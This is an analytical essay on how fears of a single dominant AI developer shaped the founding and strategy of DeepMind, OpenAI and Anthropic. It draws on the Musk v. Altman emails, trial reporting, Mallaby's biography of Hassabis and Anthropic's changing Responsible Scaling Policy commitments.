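Researchers can control what participants in an experiment expect, but they have to infer what the founders of AI labs expected from what the founders wrote and said. An unusual amount of that material is public for OpenAI because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued it in 2024. He accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its partner Microsoft of betraying the lab's purpose as a nonprofit. Less is public about DeepMind, the lab that Google bought in 2014, and much of the information about it in the published emails comes from people who were competing with it.

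Some of the emails became public through court filings, and OpenAI published others on its blog in March and December 2024. A compilation on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, puts them in order and marks those OpenAI released. Neither set is a fair sample, because lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, and in December OpenAI (2024) chose emails to support the claim in the title of its post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI also blacked out some passages. In a 2018 email, Musk wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI removed. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a version that names Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive.

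Some important conversations did not take place by email. In December 2018, Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but preferred not to put either in writing.

Witnesses at the 2026 trial were recalling events from up to a decade earlier, with a great deal of money at stake. According to ABC News, each side claimed that the other had been trying to control AGI. DeepMind's side of the story comes mainly from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis, so the book probably reflects Hassabis's view better than Musk's or Altman's. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong review that quotes the book at length, calls it a very good history but disputes some of its conclusions.

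The trial didn't settle whose account was right, because the jury never considered the merits, according to Mondaq's legal note *When Timing Controls The Outcome*. On 18 May 2026, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. The jurors had to decide whether any harm to Musk had occurred before cut-off dates in 2021 and 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). They deliberated for less than two hours after a three-week trial, WSOC-TV reported. Musk said he would appeal.

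### DeepMind's plan for a single team

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by bringing the best developers together in one team, and he imagined them working in a secluded research centre, as the Manhattan Project's scientists had in New Mexico. Mallaby calls this the singleton vision, using "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom does, to mean a single project that builds advanced AI. Such a project could lead to Bostrom's kind of singleton if nobody were close behind it, but Hassabis wanted a single project because he thought it offered the best chance of safe AI. The race models partly support his view, since a team without rivals loses nothing by stopping to do safety work.

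The plan needed a lot of money. By late 2012 Peter Thiel, an early investor, had decided not to invest more, partly because DeepMind had become too expensive. Facebook offered more than Google to buy the lab, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. In early 2014, Musk also tried to buy DeepMind. According to *Book review*, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The single team would therefore belong to one of the world's richest companies, which made it harder for outsiders to see it as a project for everyone.

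Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman later attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In Mallaby's account, they listened to DeepMind's plans, then used what they heard to double-cross Hassabis by backing OpenAI. Mallaby writes that the founding of OpenAI "represented the Fall" to people who believed in a single team.

### A Manhattan Project to beat Google

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He therefore thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI, which he thought many of the top 50 or so researchers would join. He suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world, while the staff would earn what they might at a successful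 start-up.

Altman and Hassabis both wanted many of the best researchers on one project, and both compared it to the Manhattan Project. But Altman didn't want the project to be Google's.

A month later, Altman suggested that the new lab should create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it was the safest. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to everything. The plan from the beginning was for one small group to build general AI first and for everybody to benefit.

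In court, Musk traced OpenAI to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting people before AI, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said Page had told him it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as the AI survived. Musk wanted to build what he saw as the opposite of Google, an open-source nonprofit. He also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, with no counterbalance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman did not mention Page or the insult in his first email, but he and Musk both wanted to keep Google from developing advanced AI alone.

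Before the launch that December, Musk decided the planned figure of $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. He gave $38 million in OpenAI's first years. He had chosen the announced figure partly for the impression it would make, a motive the race models leave out.

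DeepMind responded to the launch with counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. In February 2016, Brockman asked Musk whether to raise pay and listed what he knew of other companies' terms.

| Employer | Yearly pay or offer reported by Brockman |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, new staff | $175,000 salary and $125,000 bonus |
| DeepMind, offer to one researcher | $250,000 in total |
| Apple, offers to several people | $550,000 in cash, and probably stock |
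| Google, one employee | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
| Facebook, one employee | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Facebook, verbal offer to one researcher | About $1.25 million |

Musk told him to go higher, writing that they would either get the best people in the world or DeepMind would beat them. He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is the most direct link in the emails between fear of a single winner and a spending decision, since the same message contains both. Yet DeepMind's offer is the lowest in the table. Google and Facebook were paying far more, and some of their offers may have been attempts to outbid OpenAI.

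Three days earlier, Musk had written that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. He guessed that DeepMind's yearly chance of success would pass 10% within two or three years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that nobody could build AI yet because the field still lacked key ideas. Musk's rule may be sensible for one company. But if two rivals follow it, each speeds up to match a lead the other may not have, as the United States did when it overestimated the Soviet missile force.

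### What the founders meant by sharing AI

In public, OpenAI's founders promised to spread AI widely. Musk wrote in his draft of the launch announcement that the lab would "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" and keep its power from becoming too concentrated. Altman, in his version, opposed leaving AI "in the hands of the few". Musk cared about the wording because he thought the whole purpose of the announcement was to attract talent. The promise may have been sincere, but it also helped OpenAI recruit people whom richer companies wanted.

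OpenAI's founders qualified their promise of openness in private. In June 2015, Altman expected ongoing discussions about which work to publish, and in November he planned to require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016, someone warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could increase the danger. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk agreed.

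Two months later, Brockman defended the wider aim to a *Wired* fact-checker. He described a multipolar outcome, arguing that many AI systems with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. But in the same message, he promised to give away all the benefits of OpenAI's research, though not necessarily the research itself.

Committing to spread advanced AI among several groups is very different from committing to share its benefits. When several groups have the technology, the others can limit any one of them, even if it is untrustworthy. If only one group has it and shares the benefits, everyone else depends on that group's goodwill, and it could become a singleton even while sharing generously. OpenAI's founders moved towards sharing the benefits, while still fearing that somebody else would be the one group with advanced AI.

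### Hardware and control in 2017

By June 2017, Sutskever thought the technology itself had started to favour large labs. In the past, a big cluster of computers let a company run many experiments at once, which he considered a minor advantage. Researchers could now use hundreds of processors together on a single very large experiment, so a lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times bigger than before to compete.

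In July he wrote that to build safe AGI, OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year, a much larger staff, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other main AI team, had about 100,000 GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) and that Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. One planned chip could bring it almost level with Google, and exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras could put it far ahead. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

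That month, Musk also forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman answered that OpenAI would have to become a for-profit company in 2018 and, at some unknown later date, a government project. Within two years of OpenAI's launch as a nonprofit for all humanity, its leaders were discussing a version of the national project that Aschenbrenner and others later made famous.

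Musk and the other founders then negotiated for several weeks over the for-profit company. According to OpenAI, he demanded a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. His own email confirms the demand for initial control of the board, though he added that this would "change quickly" as the board grew. He expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of 16.

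On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that they had founded OpenAI to prevent an AGI dictatorship, and said they shared his fear that Hassabis could create one. They argued that it made no sense to design a company in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk had said that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiations had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. They were also suspicious of Altman, and asked why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motive.

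Musk called the email the final straw. He told them either to do something on their own or to keep OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to staying.

In 2026 Altman testified that Musk wanted complete control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract limiting it to that period (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). When the other founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk suggested passing it to his children. Altman also said they had started OpenAI partly because no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). Altman was a defendant with good reason to present the dispute this way, but Sutskever and Brockman had made the same objection in 2017, years before anyone sued.

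The dispute over Musk's control of OpenAI shows how the fear of a single winner can reappear inside a lab founded to prevent one. His control mattered so much to the founders because they thought the company might decide the world's future. If they had expected OpenAI to be one of several comparable developers, it would have been an ordinary question of company management.

### "Certain failure" and the for-profit arm

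In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI research at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded it to OpenAI's other leaders and wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". He said that without dramatic action, everyone except Google would become irrelevant. Brockman answered that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers, so the chart was a poor measure of its work.

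Karpathy had a better argument, which was that if OpenAI kept publishing its research, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy the ideas and apply them with far more computers. DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 had been about $250 million, excluding computing, and its parent company had earned about $20 billion. OpenAI couldn't raise money on that scale. Google was already using OpenAI's ideas to some extent, as Sutskever had reported in 2017 that DeepMind was using one of OpenAI's algorithms. Karpathy's point suggests that openness, which Bostrom argued narrows the gap between developers, can also widen it when the leader has much more hardware for applying others' discoveries.

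Karpathy and Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and funding AI research by selling self-driving cars. OpenAI's staff didn't want to work for Tesla, and Musk left the board in February 2018. That month Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told him there was little chance of a good future unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted he could do so meaningfully and suggested a phone call. Fear of a single winner can evidently lead people to try to slow the leader as well as outrun it.

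In December 2018, Musk told OpenAI in an email that it had no chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Altman testified that he had never forgotten the email, according to Quartz (2026). It can't have given him the idea of a for-profit company, because by March 2018 he was already designing one in which a few large corporations could invest for a limited return.

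OpenAI announced the new company in March 2019. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Any further profit would go to the nonprofit, which kept control of the company. OpenAI explained in the draft announcement that it expected to need many billions of dollars and hadn't been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. Microsoft invested later that year.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman told the jury a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to build safe and powerful AI. Whether that was true depends on how much money OpenAI needed. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. Either amount could have funded a lab that meant to do useful research or advise governments, but OpenAI needed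 billions because it meant to compete with Google for AGI.

### A promise to stop competing

In April 2018, Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the lab's principles. It warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

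The founders had expressed the same idea in private. In January, Brockman told Musk that it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died, and that OpenAI shouldn't risk destroying the world in a close race. The draft announcement of the for-profit company repeated the promise and said OpenAI would merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing.

Keeping this promise would amount to the kind of merger Armstrong and colleagues recommend, and would create something like the single team Hassabis had hoped for. The founders were therefore willing to accept a single project in the end, as long as they trusted the people running it.

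That condition is also the promise's main weakness, because OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. The most obvious candidate in 2018 was DeepMind, but OpenAI's leaders had recently written that DeepMind's chief executive might create a dictatorship, so they were unlikely to call the company value-aligned just when it was about to win. OpenAI would also have to know how close a secretive rival was. The same Charter committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the ground that policy and safety work alone would not give it enough influence, so OpenAI would have to compete for years while promising to stop near the end.

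### Whether the emails describe DeepMind fairly

Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who reported to Hassabis, called most of the claims about DeepMind in the emails "absolute rubbish". He said its staff were simply scientists trying to understand intelligence and do good with it, and that they had opened their labs to Musk and the others, who abused that openness. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) reported his response and noted that he had since become a vice-president at Microsoft AI. He was defending his former team but, unlike Musk, had seen it from the inside.

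Mallaby's book supports part of what Musk and Hassabis each said. Hassabis did want one team to build AGI, so Musk hadn't invented the idea of a single project. But a plan to gather scientists in one place for safety is very different from a philosophy of one mind ruling the world. Mallaby also reports that Musk called Hassabis an evil genius, and that his evidence was a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had worked on.

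DeepMind didn't look like an unstoppable project inside Google either. By Sutskever's account, it had to rent 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, and Brain's experiments used up its share of the computers. Mallaby describes tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

Brockman's emails also show suspicion of the Partnership on AI, a body meant for cooperation between companies. He described it as something Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Hassabis may have had mixed motives. But once a lab treats a rival's offers of cooperation as attempts to compete, the rival has few ways to reassure it. Merton's two nations that expect war are in the same situation.

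### What moved the founders

The emails are better evidence of motive than the testimony, because the founders wrote them to one another at the time. They support a link between expecting a single winner and founding OpenAI, more strongly for Musk than for Altman.

| Founder | Evidence that they feared a single winner | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Feared DeepMind's "one mind"; expected everyone but Google to become irrelevant | His quarrel with Page; his failed bid for DeepMind; benefits to Tesla |
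| Altman | Wanted somebody other than Google to build AI first | Ambition to run the company, which his co-founders questioned |
| Sutskever and Brockman | Feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis or Musk | Financial returns, which they admitted had influenced them |

By Biggs's test, the belief probably influenced Musk. If he had expected several labs to share the field, he would have had much less reason to promise $1 billion or to worry about DeepMind. He might still have wanted his own lab. Mallaby thinks Musk was bitter about losing DeepMind and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. OpenAI also says Musk spoke of needing $80 billion for a city on Mars, but it published that claim while he was suing the company.

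Altman's case is harder to judge. In his first email, he assumes that somebody will build AI and that it matters who is first, but he doesn't claim that the first developer will dominate the rest. He could have written the same email if he had thought only that Google would set bad habits for the industry. The expectation of a lasting winner is clearer in September 2017, when Sutskever and Brockman thought Musk's control might become permanent and so refused terms that could have kept his money.

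OpenAI created a for-profit company for more than one reason. Its experiments had shown that bigger computers gave better results, so any ambitious lab would have wanted more capital, whatever outcome it expected. The founders' beliefs about the race affected how much capital they wanted and how soon. Musk demanded billions a year immediately because he was comparing OpenAI with Google, not because any particular experiment required it.

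### Without OpenAI

Large companies had ordinary commercial reasons to invest in AI, and they would have competed over it even if OpenAI had never existed. Google and Facebook were bidding for DeepMind almost two years before OpenAI's launch. In pretrial testimony reported by PC Gamer, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Google was already the dominant company in machine learning around 2015, and that Microsoft was following DeepMind because of promising advances in areas such as translation.

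OpenAI was also small at first. By Sutskever's estimates, its 600 GPUs in 2017 were about 0.5% of the combined total for OpenAI, Google Brain and Facebook's lab, and even 5,000 would have been only about 4%. All the money Musk gave OpenAI would have covered less than two months of DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses. If OpenAI sped up the race in those years, it must have been mainly through its ideas, its recruits and the alarm it caused, since it added so little computing power.

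Its effect on where talent went is easier to see. In a deposition, Musk called Sutskever the most crucial recruit. Sutskever had changed his mind several times about leaving Google, and Hassabis, Page and Page's co-founder Sergey Brin had done all they could to keep him. Without OpenAI, Google, which had the most computers, would probably also have kept one of the field's leading researchers. In this respect, fear that Google would win alone led people to make the field less concentrated.

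Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. *Book review* disagrees, arguing that Mallaby's own evidence suggests Musk and Altman set off a race for reasons unrelated to China. The disagreement partly depends on which race they mean. The bids for DeepMind are good evidence that companies would have competed to hire researchers and build AI products anyway, but much weaker evidence that a second well-funded lab would have set out in 2015 to build AGI before Google did. Facebook was the richest alternative buyer, and Hassabis had rejected it because its chief executive didn't take AI seriously enough.

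Attaching DeepMind to Google gave Altman his reason for starting a second lab. Unless such a lab was inevitable, Hassabis's plan for a single team may have helped to create a competitor. An independent DeepMind might have alarmed fewer people, but it would have needed another source of computing power. A later quarrel over control among OpenAI's founders led to another competitor, xAI, which Musk started in 2023 after failing to get OpenAI on his terms.

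## The founding and growth of Anthropic

OpenAI's founders set out to stop Google from building advanced AI alone. In 2021, less than six years after OpenAI launched, seven of its former employees founded a competitor, Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. They wanted a company that more clearly put safety first, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

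In her book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes a quarrel over trust and control as well as safety. According to the group, Altman had already settled the Microsoft deal and the release of the language model GPT-3 while letting his colleagues believe they still had a say. They thought running an AI company this way could one day be catastrophic. Hao writes that Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed. Sutskever and Brockman had rejected Musk's terms in 2017 for a similar reason.

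The group also thought they had to leave soon. Amodei's teams had found scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its size, training data and computing power increase. One of the people who left told Hao that these laws meant the requirements for training a frontier model would keep going up, so "we're on a clock". Because the group expected the field to become concentrated and soon shut out newcomers, they hurried to found a lab, which at first made the field less concentrated by adding a competitor.

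### Why a safety company builds frontier models

Anthropic explained its reasoning in a March 2023 statement. It argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, work only on large models. It concluded that safety researchers needed a lab that trained such models. Anthropic admitted that this could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but it thought that keeping the most careful researchers far behind the frontier would slow vital safety work.

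A careful lab might also change how other labs behave, an effect Amodei (2026) calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Other companies can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its good practices to compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

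This plan assumes a world with several labs. Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", and raising rivals' standards would achieve little if one developer were about to shut out the rest. He also denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Someone who expected a multipolar outcome could accept the whole argument, so it is not a singleton-oriented strategy as it stands.

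But the argument does favour being in front. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, though he thinks it still works from further back. Anthropic took a harder line after the White House's accord with AI companies in 2026, saying that "you can't do safety from second place". The remark appears in a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

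A careful lab can stay close behind the leader and let others decide how fast to go if second place is good enough. But if only first place will do, it has to move faster than everyone else, and two careful labs that both believed this would race each other.

### The 2023 investor deck

In April 2023, the news site TechCrunch reported on a slide deck that Anthropic had prepared for investors. Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. It planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. Training would take about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to Future Timeline's *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (2023). In the deck,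 Anthropic also forecast that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for others to catch.

That forecast assumes increasing returns. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) reported that the deck described the planned model as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", which suggests a mechanism for those returns. The deck also gave investors a reason to hurry, since money that arrived after 2026 might be too late to buy a place among the leaders. An investor who believed the forecast and funded Anthropic would have helped to make it true.

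The forecast is that several leaders will pull away from the rest, which would mean lasting concentration but not necessarily that one of them would dominate the others. It also comes from a pitch deck, and a start-up asking for billions has to give investors a reason to act now, whatever its founders privately expect. The deck is therefore weaker evidence of what Anthropic's founders believed than the private emails are of what OpenAI's founders believed.

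A few weeks earlier, in March, Anthropic had written that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It could have meant both statements if it expected rivals to reach the same level within 18 months anyway. Still, an investor who had seen the deck and a safety researcher who had read the March statement would have seen the company very differently.

Google invested $300 million in Anthropic at the end of 2022 for about a tenth of the company, and Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion (Fortune, 2023). In November 2026, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, and investors valued it at more than $1 trillion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That was more than 200 times its value in May 2023, which was just under $5 billion.

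Anthropic tried to protect its mission from its investors by setting up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of its seven directors. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. The company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares, so a delay that hurt the share price would cost many of them money.

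### Holding back Claude, then releasing Claude 3

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in the spring of 2022. It used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and began offering it to customers in 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By then, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and set off a boom in AI investment.

A company that cared only about winning would probably have released Claude first, so the decision to hold it back is good evidence that the founders took their rationale seriously. But OpenAI released ChatGPT only about half a year after Anthropic trained Claude, which suggests that one lab's restraint doesn't delay such releases for long.

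Some outsiders thought this restraint was a lasting policy. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got that impression from talking to Amodei, and so did the writer Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022. Gwern understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to raise the standard. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the frontier. Critics accused it of breaking a promise. Some employees answered that Anthropic had never made an explicit commitment, and that holding back had only been its priority at the time.

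Whether or not Anthropic broke a promise, the release of Claude 3 may have done little harm. One defender argued on LessWrong soon afterwards that if OpenAI wanted to release its next model three months earlier, it could hardly cut the main training run or fine-tuning, because it needed a model better than Claude 3. It could instead cut safety testing or product testing. The defender thought this possible and worried that it could set a bad precedent for more dangerous models, but also thought a careless release might cause a backlash and lead to more testing next time.

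The defender also thought that OpenAI had little new reason to hurry. Claude 3 was not far ahead of GPT-4, which was a year old, and Google had published results for its Gemini Ultra model before Anthropic released Claude 3. The defender guessed that, at worst, rivals might pick up ideas from Claude 3 that would bring advanced AI three months closer.

One reader doubted that Altman would let people keep thinking Claude was better than ChatGPT. Another agreed with most of the argument but noted that companies other than OpenAI might spend more if the market looked crowded.

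The defence is fairly convincing for one release, but less so for a series of them. If each lab responds to a small improvement with a slightly larger one, no single release speeds up the race much, but together they can speed it up a great deal. The players studied by Fernández Domingos and Han similarly tended to copy a rival's last move.

### The promise to delay only with a lead

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the precautions each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the precautions in place before reaching the next level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

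In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with three that depend on what its competitors do. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

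| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay its own highly capable models as needed until its precautions are at least as good as theirs |
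| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could take over the work of large, leading research teams, or enormously speed it up, in fields where rapid advances could endanger international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic currently tests this only for AI research. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

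Anthropic has since narrowed this definition. In April 2026, it clarified that AI capabilities as a whole would have to advance twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough (Anthropic, 2026). The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* excludes a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows because of other obstacles.

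As an invented example of the promise in the first row, suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and considers any lead of more than three months significant. It could have to delay for up to five months if its rivals kept their usual pace, or up to four if they reacted to its model by working 25% faster. The policy doesn't specify how long a significant lead is, so Anthropic would decide when the delay could end.

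Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, although the race models predict the strongest pressure to cut corners in that situation. Since April it has stated more clearly that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and by July it had added that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but it has not committed to pausing in those cases.

The promise doesn't require Anthropic to seek dominance, and a lead of a few months is far short of a decisive strategic advantage. But the promise gives anyone at the company who wants time for safety work a reason to want a longer lead. As with Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States, rivals have to trust the leader to use its lead for safety.

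People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by an insider who takes significant responsibility for it, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also admits that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed itself to pausing even if other developers didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In the comments, a reader quoted an earlier explanation of such policies, which promised delay "if needed" and mentioned no exception if rivals kept going. But that explanation also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce across the industry.

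By November 2026, Anthropic may have met one of the two conditions for a required delay. In an updated filing before it sold shares to the public, it wrote that the threshold for AI-driven acceleration should be treated as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The delay also required clear evidence that no competitor was close, but Amodei wrote that month that leading American companies were "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

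Anthropic nonetheless moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It also began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Earlier in the year, it had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei estimated that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

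These delays count against the view that Anthropic will be careful only when it is far ahead. They also suggest that a lab can pause briefly without losing its influence, which weakens the argument for dropping the old promise. Tech Trenches is sceptical of the six-week delay because nobody outside the company can check the original date or see when training starts. The essay also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. A false statement in the prospectus could have had legal consequences, so the delay was probably real.

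### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

Anthropic's harshest critics begin with what its founders did at OpenAI. In 2019, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once. Researchers then considered a few dozen chips a lot, and some colleagues suggested scaling up more gradually. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the model immediately. The idea was to get ahead and then use the lead to make the technology safe.

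The critics argue that this plan gave rivals a reason to race and instructions for doing so. In January 2020, most of Anthropic's future founders published the scaling laws, which showed everyone what to expect from larger models. Some of them had also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. They meant it as safety research, but it also helped turn language models into products people would pay for. The same people then founded a second company to compete on capabilities.

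Hao's reporting supports part of this case. She found that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. She also concluded that no other company would have spent so much on scaling before ChatGPT proved that scaling could make money. If she is right, Amodei's team can't defend its work by claiming that someone else would have done it at about the same time.

The criticism continued as Anthropic grew. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by late 2026 the company was losing allies in the safety movement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to AFP's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic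 induces rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's own safety standards are woefully inadequate.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames all the leading AI companies for resisting regulation. He told Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*) that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

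Anthropic's defenders can answer that OpenAI would probably have scaled up without Amodei. Sutskever had wanted far bigger clusters since 2017, and he, Brockman and Altman all supported the plan for GPT-3. One of the critics acknowledges that Sutskever officially directed the work. Hao concludes that no other company would have scaled up, but this leaves open whether OpenAI would have done so under different researchers.

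Speed may also have had a benefit. If developers had held back while chips kept improving, somebody could later have used all the spare computing power at once, causing a sudden jump in capability. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and later became a trustee of Anthropic, thought in hindsight that this danger was real, and guessed that avoiding it was worth more than all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. Critics reply that buying more chips leads manufacturers to produce more, so early scaling may have increased the supply of computing power instead of using up a fixed stock. Neither side has measured which effect was larger.

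The other part of the defence is that Anthropic raised safety standards elsewhere. OpenAI adopted its own version of a responsible scaling policy within months of Anthropic's, and the LessWrong defender of Claude 3 doubted that it would have done so without Anthropic's example. But the same writer thought that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had come up with the idea, so OpenAI could have got it from METR without Anthropic's influence. Christiano was also refining and promoting such policies at the time.

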